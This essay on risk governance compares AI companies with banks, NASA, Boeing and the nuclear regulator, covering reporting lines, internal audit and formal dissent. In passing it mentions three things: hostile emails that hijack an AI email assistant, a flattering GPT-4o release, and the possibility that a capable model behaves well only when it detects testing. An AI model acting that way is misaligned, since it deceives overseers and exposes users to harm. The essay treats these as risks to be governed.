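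In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2", which is literally true of 1.97 but also of 1.2. A reader would plan very differently for those two values.

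METR also made its own measurements, which are quite uncertain. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using models from all developers, METR got only 1.4. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

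Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra had warned about this situation, in which outsiders get a verdict from people they may trust but can't evaluate the reasons for it.

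Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have hastened this admission, but Anthropic might have made it then anyway.

The private August report suggests that Anthropic's own staff already knew much of what METR told the public. Someone at the company had calculated a figure just below two and noted that the true figure might be higher. The public version omitted that doubt, much as a manager at Google removed two reviewers' recommendation to block Bard. An outside assessor who reads both versions can report the difference, which an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement usually can't.

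## Risk officers in banks: reporting to the board against working inside the business

Nobody can yet test statistically whether an AI company is safer when its risk analysts report to the board, because there are too few companies and most don't publish their reporting lines. Banks offer better data. The United States had more than 5,000 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) at the end of 2007. The listed ones file annual reports describing their senior posts, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them at about the same time. Many had a chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole bank and has a job similar to that of a head of preparedness at an AI company.

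### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed companies that held 78% of American banking assets. They used company filings to score the strength of each company's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. On the other two, a bank scored higher if an independent director on the board committee that oversees risk had worked in finance, and if that committee met more often than the average for other banks.

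The two economists measured each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The mean was 4.7%. When a bank's risk function scored one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. For a bank with the mean tail risk, that would be a useful but modest reduction, from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

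Banks with strong risk functions in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis. The link between strong risk functions and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, so the officer could get credit for the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that had done badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and they did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. Their habits seem to have persisted despite their losses.

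The researchers tried to separate the officer's effect from the bank's culture by comparing each bank with itself over time. They also predicted each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size, changes that the bank's own appetite for risk should not have affected. The link with lower tail risk held in both tests. They concluded only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, and wrote that the two explanations were very difficult to tell apart.

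Their score leaves out whom the risk officer reports to, so the study supports a strong risk function but not specifically a reporting line to the board. When they tested the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight separately, neither reproduced all the results. They also found no link between strong risk functions and shareholders' returns in normal years. If AI companies are similar, investors will see little benefit from a powerful risk officer until something goes wrong.

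### Thirteen risk officers and their bosses

The best-known evidence on reporting lines depends on 13 banks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, began with 372 American banks but could establish the reporting lines of only 85, mostly larger ones. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 fell into neither group.

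The researchers compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, adjusting for size, capital, loans and other features. Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than banks with neither reporting arrangement, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse, a gap of about 52 points between otherwise similar banks. The banks whose risk officer reported to the board also did better on profits than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

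It is hard to believe that changing a risk officer's reporting line would save half the value of a bank, so these differences probably overstate the effect. The groups are also tiny. If one bank in seven loses everything instead of holding its value, the group's average falls by 14 percentage points. Aebi and his co-authors recorded each bank's structure in 2006, so the crisis can't have caused the reporting lines, but a cautious culture could have produced both a line to the board and smaller losses. They acknowledged that they had no valid statistical instrument to address this.

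They found no clear benefit from giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board. Banks with a board risk committee tended to have worse returns, but returns were better when the committee met more often. On their main estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year to make up for the worse returns associated with having one. The average committee met four times. A bank that set up a committee but rarely used it may have done so mostly for appearances.

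Aebi and colleagues recommended putting the chief executive and the chief risk officer on the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board. They warned that this might reduce a bank's performance in normal times.

The value of reporting to the board also depends on the directors. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, cite their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the crisis. In Aebi's American sample, however, banks with more directors from finance did no better and sometimes worse. Directors who understood the products may also have been more eager to buy them. An AI company could have the same problem with a board full of machine learning researchers, who would easily understand the test results but might badly want the model released.

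### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better experiment, because it forced some banks to create posts and committees they had not chosen. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that either requirement made banks safer.

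CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) describes two comparisons. The first was between banks that had to change and banks that already complied. Some large banks had complied for years. Fifth Third Bancorp in Cincinnati, for example, had had a risk and compliance committee since 2003, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. The second comparison was between banks just above the $10 billion threshold and banks just below it. Across 120 versions of the analysis, the new structures were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect.

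This is stronger evidence about causes than either of the earlier studies, but it answers a narrower question, because a bank complied by having the officer or the committee, however little power they had. The researchers also could not run the second comparison for risk officers, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion line. Their results are therefore compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's. A well-paid executive with an active committee may help a bank that wants to control its risks, but a bank can also hire someone to satisfy a regulator and then ignore them. AI companies could similarly improve their scores for risk governance by creating the post of chief risk officer, without changing any of their launches.

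Appointing a risk officer may even have encouraged some banks to take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) suggest why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared after many of them had appointed chief risk officers. The officers, they suggest, arrived wanting to maximise profit for a given level of risk, which made derivatives attractive. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said that the officers "rebranded themselves" and saw derivatives as a way to take as much risk as the rules allowed. She added that other managers may have become less careful once somebody else was responsible for managing risk.

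An AI company's safety framework could have the same effect. If a model scores just below a danger threshold, an analyst might see this as a near miss or as permission to launch. Dan may stop thinking about hostile emails because Ruth is there to do it.

### HBOS and Credit Suisse

Two expensive failures show that a bank can employ risk staff and still get little protection from them. HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, lent heavily to property companies and needed a rescue in 2008. A parliamentary commission on banking standards reported on the collapse in 2013.

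The commission found that HBOS's central risk function had a lower status than the divisions that made the loans. Successive heads of risk lacked experience of running such a function and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. An executive who expects to run a lending division later has a strong reason not to annoy the people who run it now. HBOS's risk staff were present and could speak, but they were too weak to restrain the lenders.

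Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at HBOS until the bank dismissed him in 2004, told members of Parliament in 2009 that he had warned it was growing too fast. HBOS answered that its auditor, KPMG, had investigated his allegations and found them without merit. The bank's later collapse makes his warning look prescient, but it doesn't settle why HBOS dismissed him.

Credit Suisse failed in a different way. In March 2021 the Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm managing one family's money, could not pay what it owed. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the firm reported its findings in July 2021.

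Archegos had used Credit Suisse to make huge bets on a few shares, putting up collateral of about 7.5% of the bets' original value. If a $100 million position rose to $150 million, the original $7.5 million of collateral covered only 5% of it, so a modest fall in the shares could cause losses larger than the collateral. Credit Suisse had earned about $17.5 million from Archegos in 2020, a tiny fraction of what it eventually lost.

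Credit Suisse had risk staff inside the business that dealt with Archegos and a separate, central credit risk team. Both teams knew that Archegos had exceeded its limits. A committee of senior managers discussed the client in September 2020 and again in early March 2021. The risk team inside the business asked Archegos to accept collateral requirements that would rise with its bets, but Archegos kept postponing the conversation. Meanwhile, Credit Suisse paid it $2.4 billion in trading gains.

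These analysts saw the danger but failed to insist. Nobody had shut them out, and their superiors had not simply overruled them. According to the investigators, the bank's most senior executives learned how serious the problem was only in the week of the default. Under the Swiss rules set out in FINMA's *Circular 2017/01 Corporate Governance Banks*, the board already had the power to appoint and remove the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. This independence at the top was of little use while the concern remained several levels below.

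A firm limit might have helped more than another reporting line. If new trades with Archegos had stopped automatically after ten days over a limit, the business would have had to ask for an exception, and the analysts would not have had to persuade anyone to act.

### Risk managers who sit with the business

Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes compared three ways of organising risk staff in a 2012 article for Harvard Business Review. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, independent experts periodically questioned spacecraft engineers during projects that lasted years. Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, had a small team of facilitators run workshops where managers ranked their own risks. JP Morgan's private bank embedded risk managers beside the people who managed clients' investments, because one trade or a bad day in the markets could change the bank's risks long before the next scheduled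 review.

AI companies face risks that change slowly and risks that change quickly. Releasing a new model is like launching a spacecraft, because the company makes a few large decisions after months of work and some mistakes are irreversible. Adding features to an email assistant is more like trading, because Dan's engineers can change the assistant's risks in an afternoon. It would be sensible to embed an analyst in Dan's team and have independent experts examine the underlying model.

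Embedded staff also have more chances to be useful, which can give them influence. In a 2015 study of risk managers at two large British banks, Matthew Hall, Mikes and Yuval Millo traced influence to "toolmaking", which meant building tools that people outside the risk function used in their own decisions. The risk managers also needed to stay involved in interpreting the results.

Ruth's 500 hostile emails could become a tool of this kind. If Dan's engineers run them every night, her work affects the assistant even when nobody invites her to a meeting. But if she hands over the test and leaves, the engineers may train the assistant to resist only those emails. Someone has to keep writing new emails and explain why a better score might not mean a safer product.

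Some risks are hard to test for. In another study, Mikes distinguished risk functions devoted to measurement from more sceptical ones, which give top management expert opinions and descriptions of possible futures. The testers who thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt off were offering opinions to people who wanted measurements. A company that expects both is less likely to treat an opinion without a number as a failed measurement.

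Kaplan and Mikes warned that embedded risk managers may "go native" and help to make deals they should be questioning. This can happen without any threat or bribe. After six months beside Dan's engineers, Ruth likes them, knows how hard they have worked and has helped to solve many of their problems. She has also begun to think of the assistant as partly hers. When 10 hostile emails still succeed, she may sincerely consider that a small number, while an analyst who had never met the team would focus on the 10 people's bank statements.

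JP Morgan gave embedded risk managers two reporting lines, one to the business and one to a central risk function. Under this arrangement, Dan would set Ruth's daily priorities, and the head of risk would decide her pay, promotion and next posting. If she and Dan disagreed about a launch, the head of risk would take the matter to someone above them both.

This arrangement only works if her reporting line to the risk function is the one that affects her career. Many companies would let Dan write her annual review and ask the head of risk for comments, which would give the head of risk very little power over the result. Even if the head of risk controls her pay, the analyst might want Dan's job one day, as the heads of risk at HBOS wanted jobs in the divisions. The company could reduce this problem by creating senior posts in the risk function that pay as well as Dan's. It could also move analysts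 to another team every year or two, though it would lose some of their knowledge of the product with each move.

The two reporting lines also need to stay separate until high in the company. At OpenAI, they would meet at the vice president who runs both research and safety. Having two managers can also lead each to assume that the other is dealing with a problem. Credit Suisse had risk staff both inside the business and outside it, and neither team forced a decision in time.

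### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks usually organize these roles using the three lines model. The business is the first line, which takes risks and is responsible for managing them. The central risk function is the second, which helps and challenges the business. Internal audit is the third, and it tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. In Ruth's company, Dan's team has to fix the email assistant, the risk function has to challenge the fix, and an auditor has to check whether it really did.

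Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should copy the third line, internal audit. Part-time directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. A head of internal audit could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, when it was trying to find out which features the safety board had approved. Schuett writes that it is hard to know what an audit team would have changed.

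He gives several reasons why a company's tests of its models might mislead its board. The company may not test for a particular ability at all, or its laboratory tests may be a poor guide to how people will use the model. Staff who want to launch may play down a worrying result. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests, attend the meetings where staff discuss the results, and challenge convenient interpretations.

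Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer whose research lead threatens to fire her for objecting to a release could go to an auditor, who does not work for management but is allowed to see confidential material. The auditor could then take the case to the board. OpenAI's current policy has no such route.

He acknowledges that audit creates work and may delay launches. If auditors found a flaw in a company's tests, the company might need weeks or months to repeat them. Senior managers can also find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so he wants outside assessors as well. The benefits depend heavily on the auditors themselves, and few candidates know both auditing and AI. Auditors also have no settled method to follow.

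Schuett cites studies linking internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but HBOS and Credit Suisse both had internal auditors and still failed. For an AI company, the main reasons to have an audit team are that it costs little compared with a bad launch and that no one else inside the company has the job of telling the board when its information is poor.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* makes more practical proposals. Auditors could examine the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance. Checks on models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts, interfere most with launches and go out of date quickly as people find new ways to defeat the safeguards. Checks on governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer. They cover the approvals needed before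 a release, the routes for escalating a concern and the power to override a decision.

A governance audit could directly measure analysts' exclusion from launch decisions. An auditor could pick 20 launches from the past year and find out when the analysts first heard of each one, whether they tested the version customers received, and what happened to their advice. The auditor might learn more from a week of reading emails and calendars than from years of press reports. The audit would also cover launches that caused no harm and drew no complaints.

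The company would have to choose between auditors who know it well and independent ones. One proposed compromise is to employ a head of audit, bring in outside specialists, and restrict the most sensitive material to a few people. Annual audits may be too slow, since developers were releasing major models roughly every 110 days, which allows about three releases between audits. The proposals therefore include quarterly audits, quick reviews when something changes, and continuous checks.

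### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Public supervisors can punish banks for managing risk badly, which gives bank risk officers leverage that AI analysts mostly lack. The German supervisors quoted in *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk* let banks take risks but check whether they manage them in a "reasonable" way. They watch large and risky banks more closely, talk to them continually and can impose sanctions if needed. A risk officer can tell a reluctant chief executive that the supervisor will ask about a particular loan. AI companies now face some legal duties in California and the EU, but their analysts would struggle to name an official likely to ask about next week's launch.

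Capital rules also make a bank's risk estimates affect its profits. *Fit and Proper Requirements in the EU Banking Sector. A Step Further* explains that European banks must hold internal capital that is adequate for the risks they face. If the risk function raises its estimate of the risk in a set of loans, the bank may need more capital to support them, which makes them less profitable. The loan officer then has a reason to care about the estimate even if he doesn't respect the person who made it. By contrast, when Ruth doubles her estimate of the harm from hostile emails, Dan's costs stay the same unless someone senior decides to act.

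Banks can also find out within a few years whether their risk officers were too pessimistic, because they make thousands of loans and see how many borrowers fail to pay. Researchers can do the same across banks using daily share prices. The gravest dangers from AI have no such history, and a good record of launches is weak evidence that they are unlikely. If each launch carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have about a 90% chance of completing ten launches without one. An analyst who had correctly warned of the risk before each launch would then probably seem to have been wrong ten times.

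## Engineers' dissent at NASA, Boeing and the US nuclear regulator

By January 1986 the space shuttle had flown 24 times, although some engineers who worked on its booster rockets doubted the reliability of a seal inside them. On the evening of 27 January they advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger in the cold. NASA launched it the next morning. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

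Public investigators could make witnesses testify about Challenger and read NASA's internal messages, so their reports show who knew what, and when, in far more detail than anyone has about an AI launch. NASA and the aircraft maker Boeing also changed their organisations after fatal accidents, and there is some evidence of how those changes worked.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters in sections and sealed the joints between them with rubber rings called O-rings. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (-3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and on that flight Boisjoly had seen more soot blown past a ring than on any other.

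The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening from testimony. Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a conference call with NASA staff in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The engineers had hurriedly prepared 14 charts, according to Boisjoly's account in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

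NASA's managers disputed the evidence, pointing out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not obviously to blame. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

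Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

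Within Thiokol, managers overruled the engineers. Boisjoly testified that he had his say and that managers were entitled to decide against an engineer. But the officials in charge of the launch decided without hearing the engineers' objection, which is closer to exclusion. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle projects manager at Marshall, chose not to pass the objection on, although his deputy had suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Late that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

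Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit. He said this in hindsight, after seven people had died, but the commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

Mulloy said the contractor had settled the matter at the proper level, and that his staff solved many problems without telling Aldrich. Solving problems at lower levels is generally reasonable, because nobody could run a shuttle programme if every engineering argument reached the top. But it isn't clear that this matter was settled, because the contractor withdrew its advice not to launch after half an hour of private discussion, with no new test results.

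The call also reversed the burden of proof. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its rocket was ready, but that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". NASA staff asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rubber sprang back. The evidence was too weak to show whether the joint would hold at 26°F. Because the engineers now had to prove the danger, this uncertainty counted in favor of launching, when NASA would normally have treated it as a reason to wait.

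In a first call that afternoon, Thiokol's staff had favoured waiting until noon or later the next day. Mulloy was right that a permanent limit of 53°F needed careful thought, but NASA could have postponed that launch and debated the limit afterwards. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

### Columbia and the photographs NASA never took

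On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and hit the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day but could not see the damage. The foam had made a hole in the front edge of the wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

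Staff asked three times for military images of the wing. Bob Page, the head of the group that reviewed launch film, made the first request on the second day of the flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, a reprint from the official investigation. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, made the other two. On 22 January two NASA managers contacted the Defense Department, and military staff began looking for suitable cameras.

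NASA cancelled the request for military images of the shuttle within 90 minutes, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the images. None of the managers she asked had one, and she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. She worried about the time needed to turn the shuttle towards the cameras, and notes from that day record her view that NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

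A contractor's manager told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what this phrase meant, most shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they wanted for assessing it. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who had sent one of the requests, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

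Ham ended the search for images without hearing from the people who needed them, so this was mostly exclusion. The engineers contributed by sending their request through their own engineering managers instead of the mission's channels, which made it look like a matter of engineering interest rather than a mission need. They also took the cancellation as a response to their request, though it was partly a response to someone else's.

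Better access might not have been enough. The team's software predicted that the foam would have gone through the protective tiles. The engineers discounted this because the software usually overestimated damage, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the software. They never fully explained these uncertainties to the mission's managers, who did not ask. If Ham had invited the team to a meeting, she would probably have heard a fairly reassuring estimate and a request for pictures to check it.

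NASA later concluded that it might have been able to send another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day of the flight, the day of the cancellation. Page's request, made five days earlier, had offered a much better chance of confirming it in time.

NASA's safety staff attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings, but the board found them passive. The agency's most senior safety official left the decision about images to the shuttle's managers. In its chapter *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the board added that safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. An AI company that includes its analysts in launch meetings could easily have the same problem.

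The managers' confidence came largely from earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied the Challenger launch, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept a fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. The board applied her idea to both accidents. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit the wing or gas to leak past the O-rings. After the first incidents, engineers judged the damage tolerable, and each safe return then became evidence for flying again. In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster, and NASA launched the next shuttle anyway. During Columbia's flight, Ham looked up the reasoning behind that decision and called it "lousy".

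On this account, each decision to fly looked reasonable compared with the previous one, so neither accident required anyone to be reckless. If Ruth's company launches the email assistant with 10 successful attacks in 500 and hears of no thefts, 12 in 500 may seem acceptable for the next version.

### Technical authority and formal dissent

After Columbia, NASA separated responsibility for technical requirements from responsibility for schedules and budgets. NASA (2013) traced both this "technical authority" and its protection of dissenting opinions to the board's report. Engineering, safety, and health each have a technical authority. Each authority has its own chain of command up to the Administrator, who heads the agency, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. They also have some funding of their own, so a programme manager who dislikes their advice can't simply cut their budget.

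Suppose NASA's engineering authority requires a test of a valve at -20°C, and a programme manager short of time wants to skip it. The manager must ask the authority for a waiver. If the authority refuses, its decision binds the programme, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*. The manager can accept the refusal or ask for a review at a higher level, where a more senior programme manager and a more senior engineer try to agree. If they fail, the dispute goes to the next level of both management and engineering.

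This limited decision right puts the burden of proof back on the person who wants to fly. In 1986 Boisjoly had to prove that the joint would fail. Under the newer rules, anyone who wanted to launch in the cold would have to persuade the engineering authority to waive the cold-weather requirement, if NASA had written one. As Mulloy pointed out, NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the joints before the Challenger accident.

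Individual engineers can also raise a formal dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, listed three conditions for doing so. The disagreement must have a sound rationale, the engineer must think it important enough for higher management to review, and the engineer must ask for the dissent to be recorded and resolved. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not qualify. According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a dissent can rise level by level to the Administrator.

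Rocha would have benefited from this procedure because it makes going over a manager's head a normal part of the job, but he would still have had to start it himself. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators they had expected ridicule if they pressed their concerns, and nobody at Thiokol spoke when NASA asked for objections. Research on silence at work helps explain why inviting people to disagree is often not enough.

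The best-known test of the new arrangement came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle launched in July and returned safely.

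The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, just as 24 flights did not prove the O-rings safe. The procedure still worked as intended, because Griffin knew exactly who objected and why, and the objectors could explain publicly what had made the risk tolerable to them.

There are also signs of problems with NASA's system. In a 2018 review, the *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, NASA decided to keep the technical authorities' independent funding but to clarify their roles and improve the dissent process. The *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) called for NASA to look for gaps in that funding and tell staff how to escalate a dissent, which suggests that some staff did not know how. NASA revised the dissent procedure again in 2020, when it adopted the name "formal dissent", and clarified parts of the technical authority's role in December 2023, according to its governance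 handbook (NASA (2023)).

NASA told its staff that dissenting opinions had led to changes in many cases. A count of all dissents and their outcomes would be much better evidence.

An AI company could easily copy part of this. If Ruth's group owned the rule that analysts must test the final version of a product, Dan would need its permission to launch without the test. He could appeal to more senior people, but he couldn't avoid the test just by delaying until the launch date. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't have this power.

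### Boeing's change of reporting line

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to more than 1,000 Boeing employees, who inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests. They must act independently of the company. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a congressional committee later published, 39% of the certifying staff who responded had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

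Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2019 Boeing's board accepted a recommendation that all the company's engineers report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. Many had previously reported to managers of the business whose aircraft they worked on. Boeing also created a product safety organisation, whose leader reported both to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board. In 2021 it began administering its certifying staff separately from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the certifying staff an ombudsperson.

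In February 2024, an expert panel published the independent review that Congress had ordered, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and held over 250 interviews. It found that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation and gave staff a clearer message about their independence. However, managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs.

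Some employees told the panel that they had raised a safety concern and then did not get a pay rise they expected, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Others described changes in their leaders' behaviour, or new assignments they had not asked for. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, and Boeing said it strictly prohibited retaliation. But employees who suspect retaliation will be cautious about raising another concern, even if their suspicion is wrong.

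The change of reporting line was also incomplete. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, "despite the 'on paper' change". Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. A certifying engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over the engineer's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's certification work.

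Other problems could not have been fixed by changing who reported to whom inside Boeing. FAA staff told the panel that their managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. The panel asked the FAA to require consultation before such decisions. The same could happen to an AI analyst if she rejected a launch and her chief executive then agreed terms directly with a regulator.

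Executives' pay gave them only a weak reason to care about safety findings, since the panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual incentive award for 2022. Staff also doubted that Speak Up, the internal reporting channel Boeing launched in 2019, would keep them anonymous. Most preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and resolved those reports systematically. In some cases, a manager might investigate a report from within his own reporting chain.

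The panel could not measure how much the reforms had helped because Boeing did not give it figures on their effects. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). In its *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report*, Boeing described its efforts to create a culture in which every employee feels safe to speak up.

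In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that an employee outside the certifying unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the allegation is correct, such pressure continued for at least four years after the engineers' reporting line changed. The case also shows the value of a decision right, because Boeing could not deliver the aircraft without the signature.

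Another failure in the same period had little to do with the reporting line. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts were missing and blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. The factory had failed to record the work on the panel, so having engineers report to the chief engineer did not prevent the failure.

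Whether a reporting line to the chief engineer helps also depends on what the chief engineer does under pressure. Boisjoly and Thompson already worked for Lund, a vice president of engineering. Lund presented their recommendation to NASA, and about two hours later he joined the managers who reversed it.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, wants AI companies to be as careful as nuclear plants are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, has procedures for staff who think it has made a mistake. An employee who disagrees with a decision still in preparation can record a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has taken a position, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion".

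The employee explains the disagreement in writing, and the agency appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the original decision. The employee can suggest people for one seat. The panel studies the question and reports to a senior manager, who decides. An employee who loses can normally appeal to the executive director, the agency's top staff official.

Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a formal dissent in 2013. Newly studied earthquake faults nearby might cause stronger shaking than the plant's licence allowed for, and he argued that the plant should not run until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand it. Reviewers concluded that earlier analyses already covered the shaking. A senior manager agreed with them, and the NRC's executive director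 rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014.

Peck lost, but people who had not made the original decision examined his argument and considered whether the decision was correct. He received written reasons that outsiders could later read. Ruth would get much less from OpenAI's review of safety concerns, which mainly checks whether the right people decided with enough information.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, draws a similar distinction in *Stifling Dissent*. Some federal agencies only make sure that their leaders hear a dissent, while others investigate it and reach a conclusion. The agencies that investigate are mostly ones where the disagreements are technical, such as the NRC. The group found few public success stories across federal dissent channels, although some successes may go unreported.

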